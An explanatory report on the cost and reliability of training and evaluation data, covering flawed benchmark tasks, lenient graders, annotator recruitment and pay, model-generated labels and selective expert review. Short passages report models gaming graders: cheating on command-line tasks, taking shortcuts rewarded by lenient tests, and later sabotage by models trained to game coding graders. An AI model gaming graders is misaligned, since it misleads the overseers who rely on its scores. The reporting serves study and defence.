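In the 2024 audit of SWE-bench, 93 developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might fail valid solutions. In one task, the description said only that a setting had no effect, but passing the hidden test required a warning with exact wording that the description never gave. OpenAI discarded a task if any one of its three reviewers found a serious fault, and acknowledged that this was probably overzealous. But many of the faults were clearly real. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original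 benchmark to 33.2% on the 500 tasks that became SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement wasn't only due to easier tasks.

Each of those 500 tasks had passed three reviewers, which is partly why Epoch AI was confident that only 5 to 10% were flawed. The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points to a higher figure. It covered 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Of these, 35.5% had tests that required one particular implementation, 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems. The total of 59.4% applies only to this difficult subset, but those 82 tasks make up 16% of the full benchmark even if every other task is sound. The true share may be higher, because an audit of tasks that a model fails will rarely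 find tests that are too lenient.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but retracted the recommendation after auditing it too. In the audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole benchmark is broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

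A faulty task in these benchmarks distorts a score, but in a training set it can distort the model itself. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, audited their training environments before launch and still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single training run. Some publicly available environments leaked answers, and others contained broken tasks. The team eventually audited records of the model's attempts every one to three days. A team can stop revising its instructions to annotators, but it has to keep checking a grader for as long as a model trains against it.

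### How a design fault differs from a labeling error

Collecting more labels per item reduces the effect of annotators' random mistakes, but not of mistakes caused by the guideline. If each annotator independently mislabels a random tenth of the items, a majority vote of three is wrong on only 2.8% of items, and a vote of five on 0.9%. But if the guideline misleads everyone on the same tenth of the items, the vote is wrong on all of those items however many people take part.

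A faulty grader applies the same rule to every attempt at a task, which produces 320 scores under Mechanize's assumptions of 64 attempts per run and five runs. Tests that are too strict may fail every attempt, in which case the task only wastes computing, but if they are too lenient, training rewards shortcuts and the model takes them more often.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) collects research on how random and systematic grading errors affect training. In a simple theoretical model, a grader that makes random mistakes still teaches the right behavior, as long as it passes correct work more often than incorrect work. Systematic false passes can make training stall or collapse. In one experiment, making half of the training graders too lenient lowered the model's true ability by 7 points. Lenient graders aren't unusual. In another study, leading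 models found ways to cheat on 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks after seeing only the task description.

The team may not notice a grader's mistakes from its training charts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulates a small learning problem in which the grader accepts some wrong answers. The grader's scores rise throughout, while the share of correct answers eventually falls. The training record doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong, so somebody has to check a sample of them by other means. The damage may also spread beyond the task. Zarov and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that models trained into gaming coding graders later misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage.

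### Can models design the tasks?

A model might be able to do this costly and error-prone design work. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that generates a task, its simulated environment and its grader for $2 to $5. The paper estimates that experts would charge $500 to $1,000 for the same work.

Their system starts from the solution. A model writes a blueprint that specifies which information solves the task, where it will be and what counts as correct. The system then builds the databases and runs the solution on them to compute the right answer, so the answer doesn't depend on a model's guess. In one example, a manager asks whether some suppliers are "hitting the mark". The agent has to find a 90% target in a policy table, work out that 78 of 96 deliveries arrived on time, and ignore decoys such as a target for something else.

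The system made two batches of 350 office tasks each and, after automatic repairs, kept 297 (85%) of the first and 280 (80%) of the second. Human inspectors confirmed that in every kept task the agent could reach the answer, no decoy blocked every route to it, and the grader matched the task's intent. In the second batch, 57% of tasks looked hard for Claude Opus 4.6 before the repairs and 39% did afterwards. The number of hard tasks fell from about 200 to 109, which suggests that nearly half of the apparent difficulty came from broken tasks, so a team that selects tasks because models fail them will collect many broken ones.

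The cost comparison is less solid. Noronha and colleagues also estimate that an expert needs 1 to 1.5 hours per task, which would mean paying at least $333 an hour. Their price for expert work falls within the range in the Epoch AI survey, so the price may be right and the estimate of hours too low. More importantly, the $2 to $5 excludes human inspection. If an expert spent half an hour inspecting each task at a hypothetical $100 an hour, the inspection would cost $50 and the task about $55. The total would still be roughly a tenth of the lowest expert price, but about 90% of it would pay for human inspection.

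The inspectors' list also didn't include trying to cheat the grader, which is what Barber and Denain's interviewees cared about most. There is also little evidence that training on generated tasks improves a model. Noronha and colleagues trained one small model for 500 steps on a separate set of 600 generated tasks and saw its training reward rise, but a lenient grader would also make reward rise at first.

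A model drafted the *SaaS-Bench* tasks too, and human reviewers kept only 45% of them. Those tasks are long, usually over 100 steps, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The rates also don't show whether *AutoGym* produces better drafts or has a less strict review.

A team could try to automate the checking as well. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, AI agents found most of the tasks that engineers called broken, and they made the review much easier to scale. They did worst on tests that check too little, which let a model score without finishing the work. The agents named this as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. For now, a team can reasonably let a model write most of its drafts, but it should spend a good part of the savings on people who actively look for flaws in them.

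## Labeling, and training people to do it

People can only find a flaw in a model's work if they know what a flaw looks like, and a team often has to pay for that knowledge before it gets a single label. The real cost of a judgment has two parts:

**cost per judgment = pay per judgment + training cost per annotator / judgments the annotator makes before leaving**

Suppose a team spends $1,000 on training an annotator and pays $5 per judgment. If the annotator makes 1,000 judgments, each one costs $6 including training. If the annotator leaves after 100, each one costs $15, although the invoice still shows $5. On a long project, the team pays for training again whenever it replaces someone.

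### Choosing the task and the annotator

How much training annotators need depends partly on what they have to produce. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing one, which usually takes longest and depends on the annotator's writing skill as well as their knowledge. Correcting an answer falls somewhere between the two, because the annotator has to notice every error but doesn't have to write the rest of the text. A correction also gives the model more to learn from, because the critique explains what was wrong, and the original and corrected versions form a comparison in which the better one is already known.

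Crowd workers are often good enough when the task uses knowledge that most people have. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recruited eight proficient German speakers to spot anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments, and kept six after a 20-minute qualification test.

Describing a film shot precisely takes more skill. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked untrained crowd workers to caption short videos. One worker described an ordinary building as a circular tower because a fisheye lens had bent its outline. Another called a dolly zoom, in which the camera moves while zooming the opposite way, a "weird warping effect". But the workers had only a one-line instruction, so the lack of guidelines may have been part of the problem.

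A team can hire people who have this skill or train others in it. Cen and colleagues mostly recruited filmmakers, designers and other video professionals, who learned the guidelines quickly. A few motivated people from other backgrounds reached the same standard after more than three months of training.

### Six hundred applicants, eight reviewers

The captioning project that Cen and colleagues describe, called CHAI, has the best public record of what it takes to staff expert annotation. CHAI stands for critique-based human-AI oversight, and each video goes through five steps:

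1. Annotators tag the video with features from a list of about 200, such as camera angle, lens and playback speed.
2. A model drafts a caption from the tags.
3. An annotator watches the video and writes a critique that explains what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model rewrites the caption.
5. The annotator revises the critique until the caption is right, and a reviewer then checks both.

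Applicants for this work took up to six rounds of multiple-choice exams covering more than 150 videos. Most professionals scored 80 to 90% within two or three exams. The team dropped anyone who could not reach 90% on a section after three attempts. Those who passed received paid training on the tagging platform and had to do a good job of tagging more than 300 videos before moving up to captioning. New captioners first practised on 100 reference captions, comparing their own critiques with the experts'.

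The paper's appendix counts the people at each step twice, and the counts differ in the middle.

| Step | First count | Second count |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | Over 600 | 600 |
| Passed the screening | About 100 | About 50 |
| Tagged videos | About 50 | About 30 |
| Became captioners | About 20 | About 20 |
| Became reviewers | About 8 | About 8 |

The main text mentions only the "top 3%" of applicants, or about 18 people, which fits the number of captioners. The first count may include people who passed but scored below 90%, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either way, about one applicant in 30 became a captioner and one in 75 became a reviewer.

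The reported length of training also differs between the main text (a month) and the appendix (1.5 to 3 months). The appendix figure is better for budgeting because it measures how long a new annotator typically needs to reach 90% on exams with unfamiliar videos.

Captioners earn $30 for a set of ten videos. They write five captions for each video, covering its subject, scene, motion, spatial layout and camera work. They get $5 more if every task is at least 90% accurate and lose $5 to $15 if accuracy falls to 70% or below. Reviewers earn $15 for a set that needs little correction and up to $35 for a bad one, so they gain by finding mistakes. A clean set costs $50 including the bonus, or $5 per video. At that rate, captioning and reviewing all 4,000 or so videos would cost about $20,000, not counting the tagging.

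Cen and colleagues say training was their largest single cost and the main reason they stopped near 4,000 videos. Their time records make the first claim believable. At 15 minutes per video, captioning 4,000 videos takes 1,000 hours, or about 50 hours for each of the 20 captioners. Training lasted 1.5 to 3 months, so if trainees spent even ten hours a week on it, each would have trained for 65 to 130 hours, longer than they spent captioning.

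The same arithmetic complicates the second claim, because another 50 hours from each captioner would have doubled the dataset without training anyone new. Training limits how fast a team can add people, but it limits the size of the dataset only if the trained people leave or can't work more hours. A project like this could cut its cost per video a lot by keeping its captioners longer.

Crowd workers writing from scratch also took about 15 minutes per video, but their captions averaged 110 words, compared with 405 for CHAI's. Almost all the extra length came from the model, whose drafts already had about 395 words. The annotators made the drafts more accurate. On a five-point scale, the project's own best annotators rated the crowd workers' captions 3.2, the model's drafts 3.9 and the final captions 5.0. These raters had trained on the project's guidelines, so outsiders might have scored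 the captions differently.

The 15 minutes also leaves out the tagging, which annotators do on a separate platform and which the drafts depend on. The claim that longer captions took no extra time is therefore true only of the captioning step. Within that step, the caption on camera work took two minutes and the spatial caption took five, partly because models confuse a person's left with the left of the frame.

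### Pay and working conditions

CHAI's base pay comes to about $12 an hour if a set takes two and a half hours. Commercial platforms advertise far more for some professions. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, lists up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, the British platform where Hakimi and colleagues found their annotators.

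The top rates are not typical. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertise for roles open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the median for law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst. Law, medicine and finance include many different jobs, so a buyer might not get the same expert for $24. But a budget that lists only "expert labels" could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since 15 minutes of an expert's time costs $6 at the lower rate and $75 at the higher.

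High pay doesn't guarantee steady work. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for an investigation that *The Verge* and *New York Magazine* published in March 2026. The Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a worker, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. The project paused without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor announced days later that it was cancelled. She later joined a nearly identical project that paid $8 an hour less and required her, in the same amount of time, to write prompts that the model would fail.

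Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed at Mercor said that demands rose while time limits and pay fell. New recruits replaced people who couldn't keep up. This costs the vendor little if anyone can learn the task in 20 minutes, but if the task takes months to learn, the vendor has to pay for that training again each time someone leaves.

Time pressure can also spoil the data. One retail specialist's time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to write prompts that would defeat them, then used another chatbot to make the results sound more human. Mercor forbids this, and its customer was paying expert rates for a chatbot's work. A screenwriter turned off the time-tracking software while he read his instructions and worked unpaid when he ran over the limit, so his recorded times were too short. A manager who used them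 to set the next deadline would have made the problem worse. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Almost Social, 2026) includes an excerpt in which one worker facing a batch of evening tasks asks how long they will last, and another asks whether there will be time to sleep. When nobody answers, they swap tips for staying awake.

Interviews like these show how bad conditions can damage labels, but not how often they do. A buyer could find out by having someone relabel samples from before and after the time limit was cut.

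### Using a model as the annotator

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, a human preference label cost $0.67 and an AI label $0.06. The task was to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The human figure is based on Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about 11 cents per 50 words, and on an average of 304 words for a post and its two summaries. The AI figure covers two calls to GPT-4, with the summaries swapped in the second call because models tend to favor one position.

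This comparison is now out of date, and it was incomplete even when it was made. It left out the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the model. It also used GPT-4's price, although PaLM 2 produced the labels in the experiments.

The results on quality have held up better than the prices. People preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to a baseline's 71% of the time, and preferred those from a model trained on human feedback 73% of the time. They had no clear preference when comparing the two models directly. In conversations meant to provoke harmful answers, the model trained on AI feedback gave harmless ones 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the model trained on human feedback. But people didn't need special training to judge the outputs in any of these tasks.

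Hakimi and colleagues made a more complete comparison in 2026. They paid $416 for human labels on 5,000 TikTok comments, while GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for $28. Filtering the comments by topic beforehand cost another $6.14. They then trained four small classifiers on each set of labels. They set aside 1,200 comments with several human labels each, using 15% to decide when to stop training and the rest to test the classifiers. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both false alarms and misses, and gives hostile and non-hostile comments equal weight.

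| Training labels | Label cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | **0.740** | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | **0.771** | **0.759** | **0.752** |

With the same number of labels, GPT-5.2's labels worked about as well as human labels on three classifiers and better on the fourth. A larger set of GPT-5.2 labels beat the human labels on three of the four, but on german-bert it did worse than the smaller GPT-5.2 set. Labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, gave results close to those from human labels. People also set the standard for the test, which if anything favored the human labels.

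Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more than 90% confident in 11 to 30% of their mistakes, compared with 2 to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderation team that sends only low-confidence cases to people would therefore miss more of the errors with GPT-5.2's labels. GPT-5.2 also marked comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 49 percentage points, and more labels from the same model would repeat that mistake.

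The saving for the whole project is smaller than the table suggests. The table's $316 was calculated as if every comment cost the same, but three or six people annotated each of the 1,200 set-aside comments, and only one annotated each training comment. Training labels made up 3,800 of the roughly 8,150 human judgments, so their share of the bill was about $194. The other $222 paid for the set-aside comments, which a team needs regardless of how the training data is labeled. Replacing only the training labels would cut the bill by 40%, from $416 to about $250, and nearly 90% of the remainder would pay for human judgment.

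Both totals also leave out the cost of designing the labeling task. Hakimi and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the comparison, since people and models used the same guidelines. But the design came out of a failed pilot, in which ten annotators with the same guidelines had to say whether a comment was anti-immigrant and agreed very little. The team then split the question in two, asking first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. With 3,800 labels from GPT-5.2, the split question improved the classifiers' scores by 0.018 to 0.050, so the cheap labels benefited from a human pilot whose cost is in neither total.

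The task was also quick for people, who spent about 11 seconds of paid time on each judgment. It is therefore a poor guide to work like CHAI's, where annotators train for months and then spend minutes on each judgment. On CHAI's videos, critiques from Gemini 2.5 Pro were a poor substitute for the annotators' critiques.

### Sending people only the likely mistakes

A team can also let a model label everything and pay people to correct it, but it then needs to know where the mistakes are. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a way to find them, which they call reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. It works as follows:

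1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair, using short instructions.
2. A reward model trains on those choices and then scores both answers in each pair.
3. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the scores support GPT-4o's choice. If they contradict it very strongly, the method simply reverses the label.
4. People label the pairs that come next in the ranking, where the scores support GPT-4o weakly or not at all.
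5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and GPT-4o's best-supported ones. The human labels appear several times, so that the larger number of AI labels doesn't drown them out.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, and the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

The method relies on GPT-4o labeling most easy pairs correctly. The reward model learns the pattern in those pairs, and a mislabeled pair tends to stand out because it doesn't fit that pattern.

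Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They also trained a language model on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's answers with those of a baseline model. The win rates below come from these comparisons.

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that people labeled | 6% | 7% |
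| Agreement with human choices, GPT-4o alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Agreement with human choices, RLTHF | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, RLTHF | **58.1%** | **62.3%** |
| Win rate, human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The choice of pairs mattered, since the same number of human labels on random pairs helped much less. RLTHF even beat full human labeling by about two points, which Xu and colleagues attribute to filtering out noisy labels. Their explanation is plausible, but the lead is small and the judge was another model.

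The human labels came from existing datasets and may have been cleaner than those a team would get from new annotators. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on human labels predicted only 72 to 79% of people's choices on closely related data, so agreement near 90% is surprisingly high. If new annotators are less consistent, their corrections will help less, especially on the hard pairs this method sends them.

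Targeting doesn't always work. Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of choosing which comments to label, and none reliably beat a random choice. They were building a training set from scratch out of comments that a model had already filtered, whereas RLTHF corrects a complete set of labels. RLTHF can also miss errors that follow a pattern. If a model wrongly flags nearly every comment about border control, a reward model trained on its labels may learn this as a rule, and the errors will then look like some of the labels most likely to be correct. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the best-supported pairs, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. This should catch a broad misunderstanding of the task, but it could easily miss a mistake confined to one topic.

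### What stays expensive

Using 6% of the labels doesn't necessarily cut the total cost to 6%. Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs to label and spends $30,000 on guidelines and training. Ordinary annotators cost $10 per label, experts cost $60, and the model's labels cost almost nothing.

| Who labels | Guidelines and training | Human labels | Total | Share for guidelines and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
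| Annotators, all 10,000 pairs | $30,000 | $100,000 | $130,000 | 23% |
| Annotators, 600 targeted pairs | $30,000 | $6,000 | $36,000 | 83% |
| Experts, 600 targeted pairs | $30,000 | $36,000 | $66,000 | 45% |

The last row is probably the most realistic for specialist work, because the remaining pairs are the ones that are hard for the model. The team saves half its money rather than 94%. It needs fewer people and might spend less on training them, but the guidelines cost the same and each person needs more skill. It still has to pay for a human-labeled test set, as in the TikTok study.

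Learning the job may also get harder, because new annotators usually build skill on ordinary cases and a model would now label most of those. The team would have to set aside practice cases and pay people to work through them, as CHAI does with its 100 reference captions, even though this work adds no new labels to the dataset.

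## Expert adjudication: who checks the labels

Experts who can tell whether a label is right usually cost more and are harder to find than the people who wrote it. A team therefore has to choose which items the experts see and what to show them with each one. Both choices affect which errors reach training.

| Arrangement | Expert checks per 10,000 items | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
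| Check every label | 10,000 | Anything the expert notices | Errors that look plausible once the expert has seen the label |
| Random spot check of 4% | 400 | About 4% of errors, of every kind | The other 96% |
| Blind second solve | 10,000 or more, each from scratch | Wrong answers and unclear questions | Mistakes that both experts make |
| Escalate the 20% that look uncertain | 2,000 | Errors among the doubtful items | Confident errors |
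| Model review, then human review | Up to 10,000 | Faults that either reviewer recognizes | Faults that both overlook |

### Checking with the label in view

When experts check every label, they read each item and accept or correct its label. This can be quick; the experts who reviewed the *LexPilot* requests spent just over a minute on each.

Seeing a label can influence the person who checks it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowd workers, some of whom saw a language model's suggested labels. The suggestions didn't make these workers faster, but made them more confident and shifted their labels toward the model's. When the researchers used these labels as the answer key for testing models, some F1 scores rose by as much as 0.56. A check like this can make labels look more reliable without correcting many of them. The tasks were subjective, though,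 so experts who check facts may be harder to sway.

The remedy is to ask for the person's own judgment first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators saw the model's output only after making an initial judgment. The output could still help them catch omissions. For example, they had overlooked an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. Graders in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) went further and wrote their own rubric before they saw the automated one.

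A random spot check costs much less, but it corrects only the errors in the sample. It is mainly useful for measuring label quality, so the team needs a rule for what to do with a bad result, such as sending the whole batch back. Like a pilot, a small sample can miss a rare fault.

### Solving the item a second time

In a blind second solve, another expert does the item without seeing the existing answer. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026), in *VIALS*, used this method for 161 questions about laboratory images such as gels and cell plots. It works as follows:

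1. An expert chooses or generates an image, writes a question about it and supplies the answer.
2. A second expert, and often a third, answers the question blind and writes a justification. Each attempt takes 16 minutes on average.
3. Another reviewer checks that the image is realistic and the question is clear, and reviewers grade the blind attempts.
4. The team keeps the question if the blind answers match the original one, or if the experts reach a consensus in a follow-up review.

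The blind attempts on the 161 accepted questions alone would take 43 hours with one extra expert per question and 86 hours with two. Lau and colleagues justify this effort by citing an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects. The audit estimated that 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry questions had untrustworthy reference answers.

A second solve works because independent experts rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each of two experts gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of questions and share a wrong answer on only 1%. When the answer is open-ended, such as a cell count, two wrong answers are even less likely to match. The advantage disappears if both experts learned the same faulty rule. Agreement reached through discussion isn't independent evidence either, because one expert may have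 persuaded the other.

This check becomes expensive for long tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) contains 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts and bank records, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Two people independently complete each task, so solving a typical one twice takes about 3.2 hours and would cost $128 at a hypothetical $40 an hour. They also check that the instructions are sufficient and that the grader rewards the intended result.

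Solving a task honestly may not reveal that its grader is too lenient. If a task asks for the shortest walking route, a grader that checks only the stops will also accept a driving route. The *OSWORLD 2.0* team therefore also has coding agents write tests that try to cheat, and reads records of leading AI agents attempting the task. The team also looks for correct work that the grader marks down.

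### Model review before human review

A model can also screen drafts before people see them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks, each with five linked work assignments and an average of 134 grading criteria. A review agent checks every draft for leaked answers, inauthentic input files and criteria that nobody could verify, then attempts the task. The task's writer revises the draft until the agent's verdict is "Accept" or better. Two randomly chosen people then each review the whole task, and both must accept it.

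This saves the human reviewers from reading broken drafts, but every accepted task still needs two full reviews, or at least 240 in total. These reviews ensure that the model can't approve a task alone. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a similar order for 4,836 grading criteria. One model drafted them, a separate model-based review checked for errors and gaps, and 71 domain experts then proposed edits and rated how much each criterion mattered.

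It is unclear how many faults a model reviewer misses. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three of the authors reviewed 127 test questions and judged 15.7% of them bad or ambiguous by majority vote. The paper compares this with 2.6% for GPT-5.4 and 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither of those percentages matches a whole number of questions out of 127, so the models' figures probably describe a larger set. The human sample also deliberately included extra questions that a model had flagged. Models may well be more lenient reviewers, but this comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

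### What selective review saves

All of these arrangements except the spot check require a person to look at every item that enters the dataset. Escalation avoids this by accepting most of the models' labels and sending only the doubtful ones to people.

In *TRAE*, Lee and Kim (2026) used escalation to sort sentences from company reports into environmental, social, governance and irrelevant. Three inexpensive models each gave a label and a confidence score. The system accepted a label only if all three models agreed and their confidence reached a threshold, and experts decided the rest. They tried thresholds of 0.90 and 0.70 on 18,270 training sentences, then trained four classifiers on each version of the data.

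| | No experts | Looser threshold | Strict threshold | Experts label everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sentences sent to experts | 0% | 12.7% | 49% | 100% |
| Estimated annotation time | not given | 5 days | 3 weeks | 7–8 weeks |
| Estimated cost | $107 | $81 | $237 | $511 |
| Accuracy of the four classifiers | 82–83% | 84% | 84–85% | not tested |

The dollar figures are useful only as ratios. At full-time hours, $511 for seven or eight weeks of work is less than $2 an hour, and Lee and Kim call it a lower bound. The two middle columns also appear to leave out the cost of running the models, since 49% of $511 is already $250. Adding the full $107 would reduce the savings from 54% and 84% to 33% and 63%. At realistic expert wages, the cost of the models would hardly matter, and the savings would be close to the share of sentences that experts skip.

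An hour of expert review seems to improve accuracy most when it goes to the most doubtful sentences. At the same threshold, sending the most doubtful eighth of the sentences to experts raised the classifiers' accuracy by about two points on average. Sending nearly four times as many added just under one more point. The test had only 1,000 sentences, so that last gain amounts to about nine sentences and could be due to chance. But a team that sends the worst cases first should expect smaller gains from the rest.

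Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, sent a much smaller share to people. Their system, DREAM, decides whether a passage supports the answer to a search query:

1. Two copies of the model Llama 3.3 start from opposite positions, one arguing that the passage is relevant and the other that it isn't.
2. Each quotes evidence, criticizes the other's argument and gives a label.
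3. If the labels match, the system accepts them. If not, the models debate for one more round.
4. If they still disagree, crowd workers read the debate and decide.

Graduate-level specialists labeled the 700 passages in the test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of relevant passages labeled correctly and the share of irrelevant passages labeled correctly.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cost per item | Delay per item | Sent to people |
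|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three crowd workers, majority vote | 93.8% | $0.10 | 30 seconds | 100% |
| One model | 73.9% | $0.00007 | 1.3 seconds | 0% |
| One model, escalating when unsure | 82.1% | $0.00007 + people | 1.3 seconds + people | 3.5% |
| One model, escalating when unsure | 96.3% | $0.00007 + people | 1.3 seconds + people | 50% |
| Two debating models (DREAM) | 95.2% | $0.00047 + people | 4.3–8.6 seconds + people | 3.5% |

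For the methods that escalate, the accuracy covers only the items they label themselves. DREAM's overall accuracy, after crowd workers decide the remaining cases, is almost the same at 95.1%. Debate was much better than a single model's confidence at identifying which items people should see. Escalating by confidence did as well only when half the items went to people.

Ban and colleagues call DREAM 200 times cheaper than human labeling, but that figure counts only the cost of the models. When they used DREAM to label 116,622 passages, people decided 4,056 of them for about $506, or 12.5 cents each. The models would have cost about $55 at the listed price, bringing the total to about $561, 90% of it for human labor. Having people label every passage at 12.5 cents each would have cost about $14,600, or about 26 times as much.

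The saving depends a lot on the task. Crowd workers can judge a passage in half a minute, and models settle nearly all of these passages. Judging company reports takes people who know the subject, and half the sentences still went to experts under the strict threshold.

### Errors on which the models agree

Escalation finds errors only where the models are uncertain. On 6,000 sentences that experts had already labeled, TRAE's strict threshold accepted 2,500 labels, and 134 of them differed from the experts' choice. The looser threshold accepted 5,154 labels, of which about 739 differed. In a real project, no expert would have checked the accepted labels.

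Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because models tend to fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another on 1,000 pairs. A standard formula turns the average correlation between their errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)**

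With k = 9 models and φ = 0.391, the nine votes are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same label on 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels differed from the majority choice of 100 people. A team that escalated every pair on which the models disagreed would have sent 681 pairs to experts and still missed these 29. The sample was chosen to include many ambiguous pairs, so both numbers should be lower on ordinary data.

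Newer models have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the most confident errors of Jev, a cheap classifier that grades work against a rubric. Three language models agreed with Jev's verdict on these cases 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50% agreement. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of the shared errors may come from conventions that the human raters followed but the rubric didn't state, in which case the remedy is a better rubric. Better models may not provide a more independent check, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

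Asking one model the same question repeatedly isn't a safe test of whether its answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) drew 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so that rate is out of date. Longer debate doesn't solve the problem either. In DREAM, 5.0% of the agreements were wrong after one round, 3.9% after two and 5.1% after five.

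### Auditing what nobody escalated

Suppose models label 10,000 items and send 20% of them to experts. If 3% of the other 8,000 labels are wrong, the dataset contains 240 errors that no expert has seen. A random audit can estimate the number:

1. Draw 400 items at random from the 8,000.
2. Mix them with the escalated items and hide the models' labels, so that experts treat both kinds alike.
3. Have a second expert settle every case in which the first expert and the models differ.
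4. Multiply the error rate in the sample by 8,000.

The audit should find about 12 errors, a rate of 3%, which gives the estimate of 240. Because chance affects a count this small, the 95% range runs from about 140 to 410 errors. Halving the width of that range would take about 1,600 items. The third step matters because an expert who wrongly rejects 1% of correct labels would add about four false errors to the 12.

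At $60 per item, the audit costs $24,000 on top of the $120,000 for the escalated items. It directly corrects only 12 errors, but it can show where errors are concentrated. If all 240 errors concerned one topic that made up 400 of the 8,000 items, the audit would include about 20 items on that topic, 12 of them wrong. The team could then relabel the whole topic for another $24,000 and remove every hidden error.

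Escalating a model's least confident answers to people can still miss many errors, as a Google DeepMind experiment shows. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested people and a fact-checking model on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The model was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. People then checked the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the model. Replacing the model's answers with these votes raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

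These percentages imply that the model made about 236 errors, only about 111 of them in the 280 escalated sentences. No person saw the other 125, so even flawless human checking of those 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

### Whether model-written critiques relieve the shortage of reviewers

Skilled reviewers are scarce, as CHAI's recruitment showed, and Epoch AI's interviewees considered quality control the hard part of their work. Selective review gives reviewers fewer items but leaves them the difficult ones. If the escalated 20% take twice as long as ordinary items, reviewing them takes a third of the time needed to check everything, rather than a fifth. Escalated items may also have to wait for a reviewer.

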